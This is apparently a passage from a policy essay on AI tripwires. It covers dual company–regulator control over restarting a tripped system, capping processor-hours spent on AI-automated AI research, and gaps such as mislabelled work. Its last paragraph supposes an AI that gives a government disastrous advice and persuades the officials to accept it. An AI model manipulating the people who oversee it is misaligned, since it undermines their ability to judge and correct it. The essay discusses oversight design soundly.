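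One answer is to let either the company or the regulator tighten a limit alone, but require both to agree before loosening it. The company could restart the system after a minor trip and a written review, but a restart after a severe trip would need the regulator's signature. To prevent the regulator from keeping a system off indefinitely by doing nothing, the rule could set a deadline for its decision and send the case automatically to a court if the regulator missed it. The House bill instead treats silence as a refusal.

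The same approach could make some tripwire capabilities more concrete. California's recommendations would let the government cap the use of AI to design its successors, and CalMatters reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Processor-hours can be measured, while deciding whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" research takes judgement. A limit on those hours could pause automated research until people had reviewed it. The limit would miss gains from better algorithms, and a company might label the research as other work, so auditors would have to check what the processors were doing.

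Where no such measurement exists, as with an AI that gives a government disastrous advice, somebody still has to use judgement. But the AI might have persuaded the officials, and the company might be earning money from their contract, so it would be unsafe to give either of them sole power to stop it.
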